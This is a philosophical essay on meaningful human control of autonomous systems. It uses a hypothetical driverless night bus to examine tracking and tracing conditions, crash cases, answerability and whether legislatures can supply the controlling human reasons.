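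Some things a bus might do are directed at particular people. Suppose it locked its doors to hold a passenger for the police because its records showed no valid ticket. This would restrict the passenger's freedom of movement, which is one of the rights Asaro lists, and the passenger could reasonably demand to explain to a human that the ticket machine was broken. But that human would need to be available only for that decision, and would not have to drive the bus or watch the road.

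### Laws that change too late

O'Connell's worry about distance in time suggests another argument. A council can change how the bus will drive next month, but it cannot pass a regulation in the seconds before a collision. Nobody would then control what the bus does in those seconds, even though society would control the policy it follows.

But the bus does not need a new law for every new fact. A standing rule to brake for pedestrians applies the moment a child steps into the road, even if the legislature passed it decades ago. The legislature's slowness matters when the existing rule produces the wrong result, as it did for the man at the door. The point about timing is therefore part of the argument from unforeseen cases, because it explains why the legislature cannot be the one to deal with them. Advance oversight, such as a rule that suspends the service during floods, shortens the delay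 only if somebody has foreseen the problem.

O'Connell's exception for defensive systems also counts against a general demand for near-time decisions. These systems may have to respond too quickly for a human to decide each time. The same is true of emergency braking, so it would be odd to require a human decision before the bus brakes for a child.

### Why a person at the wheel may not be enough

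Those who ask for a human also set conditions on that person's role. Asaro calls a human in the decision process necessary but not sufficient. The person must also have training, information and time to deliberate, and must answer for the result. Without these, he writes, a person approving targets on a screen may be "no better than an automaton". Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that a person may be able to influence some parts of a process but not the most morally important ones, or may be psychologically unable to respond well in the circumstances.

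The standard road example is the 2016 crash in which a Tesla Model S failed to distinguish a white lorry from the sky. The car had a "level 2" driver-assistance system, meaning that the software steers and controls the speed while the driver must keep watching and be ready to take over. Tesla argued that the car had behaved according to its limited capabilities and that the driver was not monitoring it, despite several warnings.

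Mecacci and Santoni de Sio deny that the driver controlled the car, although its brakes worked and would have stopped it if he had pressed the pedal in time. If control required only that a car respond to the driver's immediate intentions, he would have been in control, as he would in an old car without automation. But he had two relevant intentions. He meant to leave the driving to the car, as his long absence from the controls showed, and he meant to arrive safely. These intentions conflicted once he stopped paying attention, and the car was not designed to detect the conflict.

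In Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's analysis, the car's design failed the driver twice. First, the car did not register that he was unable to step in. When he ignored its warnings, it could have slowed down gradually and stopped in the emergency lane. Then, just before the crash, it did not detect the lorry and so could not avoid it. They call this a control gap because the driver had stopped carrying out his plan and the car was not built to carry it out for him.

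Tracing was also in doubt, since the driver may have had no training in supervising such a car, and the name "autopilot" made its abilities easier to misunderstand. On this theory, the car was not under meaningful human control even though a person was present, legally in charge and physically able to prevent the crash.

### Studies of people who supervise cars

One fatal crash cannot show how drivers usually fare. Two studies from Delft each examined a larger group, covering what drivers feel as well as what the car does.

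Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, reanalysed interviews with users of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" test software, which also required constant supervision. Earlier researchers had interviewed 103 users by video call, and 99 interviews were usable. A program searched the transcripts for passages that mentioned a driving task, such as braking or changing lanes, within about 20 words of a term for safety or trust. Suryana and colleagues then judged whether the car had done what the driver wanted, which they counted as tracking the driver's reasons.

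| How the driver felt | Car tracked the driver's reasons | Car did not |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 41 | 13 |
| Unsafe | 0 | 37 |
| Trusting | 22 | 2 |
| Not trusting | 1 | 9 |

The figures are totals for accelerating, braking, lane changing and lane keeping. The row for unsafe moments looks striking partly because of the method. A driver's complaint that the car braked too late counted as evidence both of feeling unsafe and of an untracked reason. The 13 mentions of feeling safe in a car that did not do what the driver wanted are more informative. One driver kept a foot near the accelerator to override sudden braking. Another, who had never felt unsafe, braked manually when the car approached stop signs too fast. Others thought the car drove better than they did.

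Being able to step in reassured some of these drivers. The interviews cannot show whether it made them safer, because Suryana and colleagues had no recordings of the driving. They also considered only the driver's reasons, not those of other road users and regulators.

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* did record behaviour. It put 24 people aged 23 to 36, recruited around Delft University of Technology, in a driving simulator with a virtual-reality headset. They overtook slower traffic on a two-way road at a fixed 50 km/h and controlled only the steering. In each of eight automated runs, the software steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, and the driver had to intervene to avoid a collision. In half the runs, the driver and software turned the wheel together throughout ("shared control"). In the others, the software steered until the driver pushed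 the wheel hard enough to take over ("traded control"). After each run, participants rated statements such as "I felt that I had sufficient control over the automated vehicle" from 1 to 10.

Drivers reacted sooner under shared control, by about 1.3 standard deviations, and stayed further from a collision. Some of the difference in reaction time may come from measurement, because the researchers timed responses from different signals in the two modes. The researchers predicted 15 links between behaviour and feeling but confirmed only one, that drivers felt less understood by the car the more their steering conflicted with the software's. The software followed a fixed path and could not adapt to any driver, so feeling understood was not evidence that the car was responding to the driver's reasons.

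Slower reactions went with a stronger sense of control, the reverse of what the researchers expected. They suggest that a late correction has to be larger, and that a larger movement may feel more like control. Complacency seems a less likely explanation, because shared control produced both faster reactions and higher ratings for control. Participants also felt responsible in both modes, apparently because the researchers had told them beforehand that they were.

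The researchers treat the findings as preliminary because the participants were few and had similar backgrounds. They also caution that feeling in control does not prove that the conditions for meaningful human control hold. For example, an attendant on the night bus might feel in charge and accept responsibility but still react too late.

### Insufficient does not mean unnecessary

The Tesla crash shows that a driver with working brakes may lack meaningful control. Presence may therefore be insufficient for control, but it could still be necessary. Showing that it is unnecessary would take a machine that humans control although nobody could decide or intervene near the time. The Mars vehicle and the driverless metros are not examples, because the vehicle has a controller on Earth and the metros have control rooms. The night bus would be an example if humans do control it, but that is the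 point in dispute.

The simulator study also cannot show that a reliable machine needs a driver. Its drivers were needed because the researchers had programmed the car to steer at a motorcyclist.

The argument from unforeseen cases is the strongest. A bus that would drive past a man in danger has a gap in its tracking even if no such man ever appears. A human who is present is one way to fill that gap, and perhaps the only way that works now, but better rules or software would fill it equally well if anyone could produce them. On this argument, presence is a means of meeting the tracking condition, not an additional condition of control.

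Asaro's argument about what we owe to the person affected is different, because no improvement in the machine would answer it. It still holds for decisions to detain or exclude someone, but not for ordinary driving. The power to stop the system remains a sensible safety measure, and the slowness of legislation adds little to the case on its own.

Trials could help to settle whether unforeseen cases require a human in practice. Operators could run the same vehicles on the same routes with and without a person able to step in, and reconstruct after each intervention what the vehicle would otherwise have done. The case for presence would be stronger if people regularly prevented harms or wrongs that the rules allowed, and if new kinds of case kept appearing after engineers had corrected the old ones. It would be weaker if useful interventions were rare, or if interventions came too late or caused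 as much harm as they prevented. The number of interventions alone would be weak evidence, because drivers also take over when a car merely brakes later than they would like.

Asaro rules out performance as a test, so no accident record could refute him. More relevant evidence would come from asking people whom a machine had detained or turned away whether a prompt hearing afterwards gave them what a human decision at the time would have given. Even then, he could reply that a right to a human decision does not depend on whether people miss it.

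## The case that someone must be answerable, whoever's reasons are followed

Someone who sees no need for a human on board may still doubt that good rules are enough. On this middle view, the reasons that guide the night bus can all come from traffic law and public custom, and nobody has to be near it. But humans control the bus only if some identifiable person is answerable for what it does.

The original theory supports this view. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven write that systems whose actions do not trace back to some human's understanding and endorsement are outside meaningful human control, "no matter how intelligent and reason-responsive they may be". Their paper is less clear about what each of the two conditions contributes, especially whether tracking a person's reasons helps make that person responsible.

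### Which reasons a machine should track

*Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) begins by distinguishing two meanings of the word "reason". A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action. A motivating reason is the consideration that moves someone to act, which on Donald Davidson's influential account is a belief paired with a desire. If Alida brings an umbrella to work because she thinks it will rain and does not want to get wet, that belief and desire are her motivating reason. But if the day will be dry, she has no normative reason to bring it.

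Veluwenkamp found that writers on meaningful human control mostly had in mind motivating reasons, or things close to them such as intentions and plans. He thinks this is a mistake, because the theory gets much of its appeal from Fischer and Ravizza's account of responsibility, which makes sense only for normative reasons. A drug addict acts on motivating reasons, because she wants the high and believes the drug will produce it, but she lacks control because she cannot respond to the facts that favour stopping. A hypnotised person also acts on beliefs and desires, so acting on them does not distinguish people who are in control from those who are not.

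The difference between motivating and normative reasons matters for a bus that follows the law. Suppose the council receives noise complaints from Mill Road but lowers the speed limit on Mill Lane by mistake. The councillors had a motivating reason, but noise isn't keeping anyone on Mill Lane awake, and the bus slows down there anyway. One could reply that a valid law is itself a normative reason, since other road users rely on everyone to keep to it. Customs are harder to defend this way. If drivers in some town habitually failed to stop for passengers from a minority, a bus that copied them would follow a widely shared norm and ignore a strong normative reason against it. So on Veluwenkamp's reading, following laws and public values counts as tracking only if they are reasonably good.

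This reading seems to conflict with the 2018 verdict that the commander who knowingly uses an unlawful weapon has it under meaningful human control. She would not have that control if tracking meant responding correctly to normative reasons every time, but Fischer and Ravizza require only that a mechanism be capable of responding to good reasons. The commander is part of the mechanism, and she could have recognised that the attack was wrong and called it off. The night bus has no commander, so that capacity would have to come from its software or from the people who can change its rules.

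Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, objects that a car that tracked only normative reasons might be overbearing. Suppose a gambling addict tells his car to drive him to a casino, where he plans to gamble away his child's college fund. His decision is terrible, but it is doubtful that the car should refuse. Veluwenkamp could reply that people's freedom to choose where they go is itself a weighty normative reason. The problem hardly arises for the night bus, because whether it stops at the casino doesn't depend on who is aboard.

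### Why shared reasons do not pick out a person

The second half of Veluwenkamp's paper uses a distinction that Thomas Nagel introduced. An agent-neutral reason holds for everyone, whereas an agent-relative reason refers to the person who has it. A woman's reason to drive to her mother's house is agent-relative if it is that this is *her* mother. It is agent-neutral if it is that the visit would produce a certain amount of happiness, since that would equally support a visit to someone else that produced as much. Classical utilitarianism treats all moral reasons as agent-neutral. Some of its opponents hold that a person has a reason not to steal even if their refusal leads other people to steal more, and that reason is agent-relative.

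Veluwenkamp's argument has three premises:

1. A theory of meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible when a machine causes harm.
2. The tracking condition plays an important role in settling who is responsible.
3. If all reasons are agent-neutral, the tracking condition cannot play that role.

He concludes that the theory is incompatible with any view that all reasons are agent-neutral. This follows from the second and third premises alone, and the first explains why it matters.

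In support of the first premise, Veluwenkamp separates the worry that nobody is responsible for the harm autonomous machines do from the worry that we don't know who is. We may be unable to identify the people responsible because so many worked on the machine or because its software is opaque. He imagines a theory that counts a system as under meaningful human control if and only if it always chooses the option with the fewest casualties. That is an admirable aim, but if the system kills someone unjustly, we can't use the theory to tell who is responsible.

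The second premise matches what defenders of the theory have written. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say that identifying whose reasons a system follows helps determine who controls it. In a 2018 paper on lorries driving in convoy, they and two colleagues made the drivers' responsibility depend on how fully the vehicle responds to the drivers' intentions. Veluwenkamp sees the appeal of this approach, since it connects a person to an action without a direct causal link.

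For the third premise, he imagines an autonomous vehicle with an operator and a designer. If all reasons are agent-neutral, any reason the operator has to slow the vehicle down is also a reason for the designer. Neither then has reasons that the other lacks, so knowing which reasons the vehicle tracks does not tell us which of them is responsible.

The first premise seems too strong as a claim about control. If a fire destroyed the records of who approved the night bus, we might never learn who was responsible, but the fire would not change how the bus had been approved or run. The premise is more plausible as a condition for putting a machine into service, since people should know beforehand who will answer for it.

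The third premise is a problem for the claim that lawmakers control the bus even if utilitarianism is false, as long as the particular reasons the bus follows are agent-neutral. When the bus brakes for a child in the road, it responds to a reason shared by the council, the engineers, the passengers and everyone else. Its good behaviour therefore cannot show that lawmakers control it any more than the people asleep along the route do.

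### Three ways out

Veluwenkamp offers defenders of the theory three options. One is to deny that all reasons are agent-neutral. He thinks it counts against this option that so many moral theories, and so many people who are not philosophers, accept some form of consequentialism. The option would help little with the bus, because everyone would still share the reason to brake for a child. It would help only with reasons that belong to someone in particular. The council's duty to let its own residents sleep may be one, because a council in another county has no such duty to them. A speed limit imposed for that purpose could connect the bus to this council, but most of the traffic code could not.

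They can instead let machines track motivating reasons, which are states of particular minds and so always belong to someone. But the theory could then no longer rely on accounts of individual responsibility such as Fischer and Ravizza's, and would need some other justification. Tracking motivating reasons would also fit the bus example badly. One councillor may have voted for the lower limit out of concern for the residents, another to annoy a rival, and a third to end the meeting sooner. The bus would drive the same way whatever their motives, as long as the result of the vote was the same.

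Veluwenkamp prefers to drop the idea that tracking helps to assign responsibility. Tracking would then require only that the machine respond to the relevant normative reasons and facts, whether or not they belong to anyone in particular. Tracing alone would determine who is in control and responsible.

This would make the substitution claim easier to defend in one respect, because nobody would have to show that a traffic law is some particular person's reason. But lawmakers and the public would no longer count as controlling the bus just because it follows their rules. They would set the standard for its behaviour, while whoever met the tracing condition, perhaps a safety engineer unknown to the public, would control it.

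Tracing must then connect a person to the machine, but the 2018 definition mentions only what that person understands. An engineer might know exactly how the bus misjudges wet cobbles and expect people to blame her for an accident, but have no authority to delay the service. It would be strange to say that she controls the bus. Perhaps she does not meet the definition, because nobody could fairly blame her, but then the definition implicitly requires the person to have some power over the machine. Later versions come closer to stating this requirement. Under Veluwenkamp's summary of tracing, the person must have the mental and physical capacities that fit their role, and Kozlovski adds that the system must make it technically feasible to act on the responsibility. If tracking no longer connects anyone to the machine, the theory needs a requirement of this kind.

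### Reasons that come with a role

Baum and colleagues want to keep tracking tied to a particular person. They agree that machines should track normative reasons, but argue that a reason can belong to someone through their role. In their example, an AI secretary handles correspondence for the leader of a research group. The leader has a reason to protect unpublished manuscripts as a member of her institution, and a reason to make time for students as their supervisor. Confidentiality may matter for reasons that everyone shares, but it is part of the secretary's instructions because of the leader's job. Baum and colleagues conclude that a system that tracks such reasons is tracking hers.

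She exercises her control before and after the secretary's work. Beforehand, she writes what Baum and colleagues call a normative agenda, which covers four matters:

- the purposes the secretary should pursue
- the limits on what it may do
- the considerations it should weigh where the rules run out
- the situations in which it must hand back to a human

Afterwards, she reads the record and revises the agenda. Reading the record can expose faults that no single decision would reveal. For example, the secretary may have a good reason for each meeting it declines, yet over a week it may refuse mostly students, because they tend to ask at short notice.

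The night bus could go wrong in the same way. It might be right to leave each stop on time, yet over a month it might repeatedly leave behind people who walk slowly. Someone reading the month's records would notice this more easily than an attendant who was aboard on only a few nights. So for some faults, checking the records afterwards gives better control than being on board.

The demand for a human presence is strongest for weapons. Wood (2025) argues that even there, limits set beforehand on operations and targets can keep responsibility and control clear when a weapon selects and attacks its targets without human input at the time.

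The appeal to roles answers Veluwenkamp only in part. Suppose the head of the research group resigns, and her successor has the same duties and leaves the agenda as it was. The secretary behaves exactly as before and for the same reasons, but the new head is now responsible for that behaviour. So the role seems to identify the responsible person, while tracking shows that the machine does what anyone in that role should want. This is closer to Veluwenkamp's preferred option than Baum and colleagues suggest.

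They also concede that their reply restricts the theory to cases in which a principal has such a role and the system tracks that principal's reasons. The night bus as described has rules but no principal, so Veluwenkamp's problem remains unsolved for it unless somebody occupies a suitable role.

### Answering for harm without being at fault

A person's role can also explain why they should answer for an accident they did not foresee and could not have prevented at the time. Baum and colleagues call this strict moral answerability, an idea their co-author Kiener developed.

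Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, distinguishes being answerable from being blameworthy. Answerable people owe others an account of why they acted as they did. He proposes that someone is answerable for a harm if they caused it and already had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. Neither condition requires fault. In his main example, which comes from Bernard Williams, a lorry driver takes all due care but kills a child through bad luck. Nobody should blame him, but Kiener holds that the child's parents may demand an answer, and that the driver would wrong them by dismissing the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him. His answer can be short, and he might say only that he did his best and that what happened was beyond his control. Proof that he took care averts blame, though he still has to answer. Under strict liability in law, such proof makes no difference to the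 outcome.

Kiener's argument builds on John Gardner's view that a reason does not disappear when someone fails to act on it. A parent who had a reason to take the children to the beach today, and didn't, now has a reason to take them tomorrow or at least to apologise. Similarly, Kiener argues, a driver whose precautions failed ought to do the next best thing, which includes giving an account to the family. He offers this as the best explanation of what such drivers owe, but says the argument is not conclusive.

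The philosopher David Shoemaker disagrees, because he holds that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, and the careful driver showed no bad judgement. Shoemaker also argues that answerability requires an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what one did, and the driver had none because he could not foresee the accident. Kiener replies that the driver had an earlier opportunity, when he could take precautions against accidents in general. This reply suits a system without an operator particularly well, because the people behind the night bus can take precautions only in advance. Ordinary decency might explain the driver's duty to the parents without any appeal to responsibility, but decency alone would not explain why they may demand an answer from him in particular, when a witness could tell them just as much about what happened.

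When software replaces the lorry driver in Kiener's example, many people may be answerable, including the engineers who wrote the software, the team that tested it and the officers who checked that it met the regulations, so he thinks AI produces an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap. Baum and colleagues add that holding one person more responsible does not make others less responsible. The principal and the company that supplied the system can therefore each be fully answerable for the same harm.

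But someone can be answerable in this sense without meeting the tracing condition. If only the programmers understand a weapon and only the commanders accept responsibility for it, nobody meets that condition. Kiener's test would still make both groups answerable, because both helped to cause the harm and plausibly had a duty to guard against it. Similarly, many people may owe the family an explanation after a crash even if nobody had the bus under control before it. Strict answerability ensures that someone must explain a harm, but not that anyone was in a position to prevent it.

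Baum and colleagues reduce this difference by requiring the principal to do more than explain. She must actually inspect the system's behaviour and revise its instructions, and she should not deploy a system she cannot properly oversee.

Researchers also disagree about what an answer must contain. Kozlovski describes Herbert, a personnel manager who rejects a job applicant on the recommendation of an accredited program. The program is biased against Black women, but Herbert has good grounds to trust it and cannot see how it works. Kozlovski concludes that Herbert is not answerable for the discrimination, because he cannot explain the recommendation against her and is only passing it on. By contrast, Baum and colleagues hold that people keep their right to an answer even when the principal cannot reconstruct which considerations went into the system's decision.

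An official who approved the night bus because of a certified test could be in Herbert's position. She can explain what she checked and why she relied on the test, but not why the software failed to brake. The cyclist's family may reasonably want to know both, so it seems best to hold her answerable for the approval and require someone who understands the software to answer too.

### Who could hold the role for the night bus

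Three candidates could act as the bus's principal: a regulator, a fleet owner and a transport authority.

A regulator has a duty to protect road users and can forbid the bus to run, but it normally sets conditions for vehicles in general and does not decide what this service is for. The fleet owner is closer to the bus, since it has the driving records and can take it off the road immediately. Baum and colleagues say that drivers must guard against collisions because of their role, and it seems natural to pass this duty to whoever sends a driverless vehicle out. But the owner also wants to keep its costs down, so its reasons do not fully match the public's.

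The transport authority is the best candidate. It chooses the route and timetable, decides what the bus should do when a passenger falls ill, and hears the complaints. These responsibilities cover most of what a normative agenda contains. The authority did not write the traffic code, but that need not disqualify it. Baum and colleagues accept that a principal's instructions partly reproduce rules from employers and regulators, and that many of her reasons come with her role before she has written anything down. Similarly, public reasons could become the reasons of the person whose job is to apply them to the bus.

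That person has to exist, but all three candidates are organisations, and Baum and colleagues say their account does not yet cover institutions as principals, or several people who share the oversight. The authority could appoint a service director, which would also avoid the separate problem of whether an organisation can have reasons of its own. She would set the bus's instructions, read its records each week and have the power to suspend it. She would not be an operator, because she would neither direct nor supervise the bus while it was running.

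The account does not fully fit a bus without an operator. The agenda includes situations in which the system hands control back to a human, and Baum and colleagues present advance oversight as a complement to intervention during operation, not a replacement for it. A director who took the bus's calls for help would become its operator, while a bus that called nobody could only follow its standing instructions, for instance by stopping until morning. The account therefore supports a bus without an operator only where standing instructions can adequately replace a handover, as they may in a flood but not when a passenger has collapsed.

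The person appointed must also have suitable training and a practical way to act. Kozlovski discusses the 2018 crash in which an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. People debated whether responsibility lay with the test driver aboard, the engineers, the designers, Uber, or the legislators who had allowed such cars on public roads. In Kozlovski's view, arbitrarily designating the driver or an engineer as the responsible person would not have met the tracing condition.

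People may be able to become answerable by choice. In a book on the lorry driver's case, Kiener (2025) explores whether taking responsibility could be a normative power, an ability to create duties by an act of will, as people do when they promise. If so, the director might become answerable for the bus by accepting the post, though that alone would not give her any understanding of how the bus behaves in fog.

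### When knowledge and duty are spread over many people

Kozlovski points out that the theory deliberately leaves open whether understanding a system means knowing how it typically behaves or having an expert's knowledge of its inner logic. The first is more reasonable for the director, since no director could know everything about the bus. She needs to know that the cameras are unreliable in low sun, but not which part of the software causes this.

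Even this is a lot to ask. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a list by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, of what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon. It includes the weapon's range and accuracy, whether it can comply with the law in that place, whether staff could switch it off at once, and whether the enemy could take over its software. The director would have a similar list, covering hazards such as roadworks and ice instead of enemy action, and she might be conscientious and still fail to meet the tracing condition.

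Specialists can help if they share what they know with the director. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that people who build complex systems have a duty to let users find out whether the system will allow them to do what they ought to do. For the bus, this means engineers must report its weaknesses in terms the director can use, and the manufacturer must not withhold test results she needs. The knowledge can be spread among many people as long as enough of it reaches someone with the authority to act on it.

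That understanding also has to be maintained. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention a cockpit gauge that always shows 10% more fuel than the tank holds. The gauge works well for a crew that knows about the error, but misleads a new crew that hasn't been told. Suppose the director has learned that the bus brakes late on wet leaves and takes it out of service on bad autumn nights. If she retires without telling her successor, the bus is no longer under the same control, even though its software hasn't changed. A software update could have the same effect while she is still in the post.

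The theory has reason to insist on a single person, even though a group might seem able to meet the condition jointly. Suppose a safety board has one member who understands the sensors, another who knows the route and a third who accepts responsibility. If they share what they know and can act on it, at least one of them will probably meet the condition individually. If they do not, they are like the programmers and commanders, who had all the necessary understanding between them but never put it together. Counting the board as a group would then only hide the fact that no member meets the condition.

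The transport authority could test its arrangements before the bus carried any passengers. It could ask the director what the bus would do in situations such as a burst water main or a passenger asleep at the terminus, then compare her predictions with trial runs. It could also have her order a suspension without warning and see whether the depot obeyed. Baum and colleagues warn that advance oversight can produce well-kept records that make no difference to what the system does. If the director's predictions were poor or the depot ignored her, the authority would have named someone who did not control the bus, and it should keep the bus in the depot until she did.

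## Whether a legislature or a society can be the human in control

Even if a director is accountable for the night bus, most of the reasons it responds to would come from a council, a parliament and the people they represent. The substitution claim holds only if these are human reasons. But a parliament has no mind in the ordinary sense, and nearly half its members may have voted against the law that governs the bus. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe laws and regulations as the way a government expresses its reasons, but they don't explain how such a body comes to have reasons. Joseph Raz's account of rules explains part of this, and philosophical work on group agency explains more.

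### Rules as reasons

Raz held that a rule gives people a reason to do what it requires, and also a reason to disregard some of the considerations against doing it. He called the second kind an exclusionary reason. In one of his examples, Colin has promised his wife that he will make decisions about their son's education purely in the boy's interests. Colin would like to give up his job and write a book, which he cannot afford to do if he pays for an expensive school. This is a genuine reason against the school, but the promise excludes it, so Colin should leave it out of the decision however strong it is.

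A speed limit works in much the same way. A bus driver who is running late has a reason to drive faster, but the council has already weighed delays against noise, and the driver should not weigh them again. Software can likewise treat the limit as fixed and make up time only within it. If it weighed noise and delay again on every street, it would not be following the council's decision, even if it always chose the same speed.

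Raz's account explains why a rule is a reason for the people who have to follow it, but the substitution claim also needs the rule to carry the reasons of the people who made it. According to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, American schools of legal interpretation concede at most that legislators intend to make law when they vote on a text. Even that view gives a minimal link between the rule and its makers, because a bus that obeys the text does something the majority intended, whatever their motives. But this intention includes no purpose, such as quieter streets, so it cannot show that the bus responds to the reasons behind the law.

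### When a group has reasons of its own

In their 2011 book *Group Agency*, Christian List and Philip Pettit count something as an agent if it forms beliefs about the world, has goals, and acts on its beliefs to pursue those goals. A group can be an agent, but counting its members' opinions is not always enough to make it one. Suppose a council of three agrees that it should lower the speed limit on Mill Road if traffic keeps people awake there and a lower limit would make the road quieter.

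| | Does traffic keep people awake? | Would a lower limit help? | Lower the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First councillor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second councillor | Yes | No | No |
| Third councillor | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each councillor is consistent, but a council that voted on all three questions separately would contradict itself, because a majority accepts each ground for a lower limit and a majority rejects the limit. Collins and Tan, in *Legislative Intent and Agency*, describe List and Pettit's remedy, which is to let a group's position on one question follow from its positions on related questions. The council would vote only on the two grounds and then lower the limit, although two of its three members oppose this. The council's reason for the limit would be noise, but only the first councillor would accept both grounds.

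Collins and Tan build a theory of parliaments on this idea. They hold that something is an agent because it has a connected web of beliefs, preferences, intentions and dispositions to act, which they call a rational point of view. The web need not be in a brain, because they define each state by its role. Intending to eat cake, for instance, is partly believing that one can eat it and being disposed to put it in one's mouth. A group's point of view depends on its procedures. Even if every member of a university wanted to bring down the government, the university would not have that aim unless it had adopted that position.

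Their main example is the Australian parliament. A bill in the lower house arrives with a memorandum giving reasons for it. A minister then makes a speech, members debate the details, and the house votes. Collins and Tan conclude that parliament's point of view includes at least the following:

- the text of the bills it has passed
- explanatory memoranda, ministers' speeches and committee reports
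- all other statutes in force
- general knowledge about the subject of the law

Because this material is public, a judge or an engineer can often find out why parliament made a rule without knowing what any member privately thought. This helps with the common objection that philosophers' models of shared intention may not fit large assemblies, where most members have often not read the law they are voting on. *The normative construction of legislative intent* attributes this objection to sceptics such as Ronald Dworkin and Jeremy Waldron. Collins and Tan can accept the objection, since on their theory parliament's intention does not depend on what its members know.

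However, requiring bills to come with reasons does not guarantee that those reasons made any difference. If the council would have lowered the limit even without a noise problem, perhaps to please a minister, then noise appears in the record but does not explain the decision. The test of tracking applies to lawmakers as well as machines, because a bus can respond to the reasons behind a law only if lawmakers responded to them when they wrote it.

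It is also difficult to call these reasons human. On Collins and Tan's theory, parliament's intentions can differ from those of every legislator. *Legislative Intent and the Hard Problem of Content* describes the parliaments in their theory as irreducible group agents. If beliefs and intentions do not require a brain, sufficiently complex driving software might have them too. If parliament's reasons are human, then, it must be because parliament forms and revises them through people who propose, argue and vote. If software drafted and passed the laws while members only attended, the bus might still follow parliament, but it would be hard to argue that it was following human reasons.

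The substitution claim may not require a group mind. Some legal theorists, whom Collins and Tan call constructivists, think judges and others outside parliament partly create a law's intention when they interpret it. If they are right, a bus that follows the law's purpose is also responding to human judges. The controlling reasons would then come from several sources, which the theory already permits.

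### Regulators and the public

A regulator is a clearer case of a group agent than a parliament. The philosopher Peter French, whose work Collins and Tan draw on, thought a corporation was an agent because it had a chart of who does what and rules for recognising which decisions count as its own. A licensing authority has both. Its decisions are also more likely to be consistent than a parliament's, because its task is narrower and its members are not elected to oppose one another. It can observe how the bus drives and respond, whereas parliament may not return to traffic law for years. But its reasons stand in for the public's only while elected lawmakers can overrule it. Otherwise officials would control the bus, which is still human control, but not control by society.

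Apart from these institutions, the public enacts nothing and has no procedure for deciding what it believes or wants. On Collins and Tan's theory, even a value that everyone shares would not be an intention of the public as a single agent. One could reply that the bus might still track the views of millions of individuals, for example by adjusting its driving to regular opinion surveys.

This kind of tracking would not amount to control. In explaining what they mean by tracking, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention an investment fund that tracks the stock market. People who buy and sell shares change the fund's value without controlling the fund. Its managers control it because they chose the index and could choose another. Likewise, whoever decided that the bus should follow a particular survey would have a stronger claim to control the bus than the people who answered the survey.

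The situation would change if residents knew that the bus followed a weekly poll and voted to change how it drove. They would then be making decisions by an agreed procedure, like a very small legislature. So the public can control the bus when it has a way to make decisions and put them into effect, usually through elections, consultations and complaints. Customs can change without any such decision. If drivers gradually stop letting merging cars in, the bus may do the same even though nobody decided that it should.

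### The words, the purpose and present values

"Following society's reasons" can mean following the text of a law, the purpose of the people who made it, or the values people hold now. Lawyers face a related choice, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Interpretation*. Before asking how to interpret a statute, they have to ask what they are looking for, which might be the meaning of the words, the statute's contribution to the law, or the best way to resolve disputes.

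England's Highway Act 1835 shows how a law's text, its purpose and public values can differ. Section 72, which is still in force, makes it an offence to drive a "carriage of any description" on the footpath beside a road. Parliament passed the Act fifty years before Karl Benz built his first motor car, and everyone who voted on it is dead. Suppose its purpose was to protect people on foot, and people today also want pavements kept smooth for wheelchairs and object to heavy vehicles on them at any hour.

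At three in the morning, a broken-down van blocks the night bus, which could get past by putting two wheels on the empty pavement. The text of section 72 forbids this. The law's purpose gives no reason against it, because nobody is walking there. Present values count against it, because the bus could crack the paving. If an ambulance were stuck behind the bus and could get through only if the bus mounted the kerb, most people today would want the bus to move, but the text would still forbid it because section 72 has no exception for ambulances. A bus that follows the text, the purpose or present values could therefore sometimes act against one of the others.

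They also differ in who can change them. If the purpose of the Act is whatever the people who wrote it had in mind in 1835, nobody can change it now. A bus that followed it would respond to reasons that stopped changing when those people died, which makes this purpose a poor candidate for human control. Collins and Tan offer a better account, in which the purpose belongs to parliament, which continues even after all its members have been replaced. Old statutes remain parliament's commitments until it repeals them, and later laws affect how to read earlier ones. If parliament passes laws to protect disabled people, the purpose of the 1835 Act may come to include keeping pavements usable for them. Present values can become part of a law's purpose, but only once parliament has acted on them.

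Mecacci and Santoni de Sio do not settle which of these a machine should follow. They sketch a simple rule under which software acts on a reason close to the action only if it does not conflict with a more distant one. The rule lets traffic law override a driver's wish to speed. It is less helpful when the law conflicts with public values, because Mecacci and Santoni de Sio group norms and values together at the distant end of their scale.

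The text of a law suits control by lawmakers because a sitting legislature can amend it and outsiders can check whether the bus obeys it. A law's purpose is harder to check, and if the bus responds to values that no institution has adopted, someone other than the lawmakers has to decide which values count. The claim that tracking can replace operator control is therefore easiest to defend for the text of the law and for purposes that the public record makes clear. The original claim was broader and also covered social norms and widely shared values.

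### Three buses that drive alike

A machine may do everything that lawmakers want without being under their control. For example, of three autonomous buses on the same route, one might follow the law as enacted, another might do what is morally right, and the third might follow its maker's reading of the law. If the law is just and the maker reads it correctly, all three will drive identically, and no one could tell them apart from their driving records.

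Parliament then changes who goes first at unmarked junctions. Later it passes an unjust law that orders buses to skip every stop in a district where a minority lives. Finally, with no change in the law, the maker's lawyers decide that an existing rule requires less than they had thought.

| | Follows the law as enacted | Does what is right | Follows its maker's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| New priority rule | Changes | Changes, because other drivers now rely on the rule | Changes when the maker revises its reading |
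| Unjust law | Changes | Does not change | Changes when the maker revises its reading |
| Maker reinterprets the old law | Does not change | Does not change | Changes |

The unjust law makes it plain that parliament controls the first bus. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept such results, as they do for the commander with the unlawful weapon, and write that their account offers no safeguard "against evil human controllers". People waiting at the stops in that district would have good reason to want parliament to have less control.

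The second bus treats them better. It takes account of the law only where the law affects what is right, as the priority rule does by changing what other drivers expect. Parliament therefore cannot make it do wrong, but does not control it either. On Veluwenkamp's reading, which ties tracking to facts that favour an action, this bus tracks best of the three even though lawmakers do not control it, so only tracing would identify who does.

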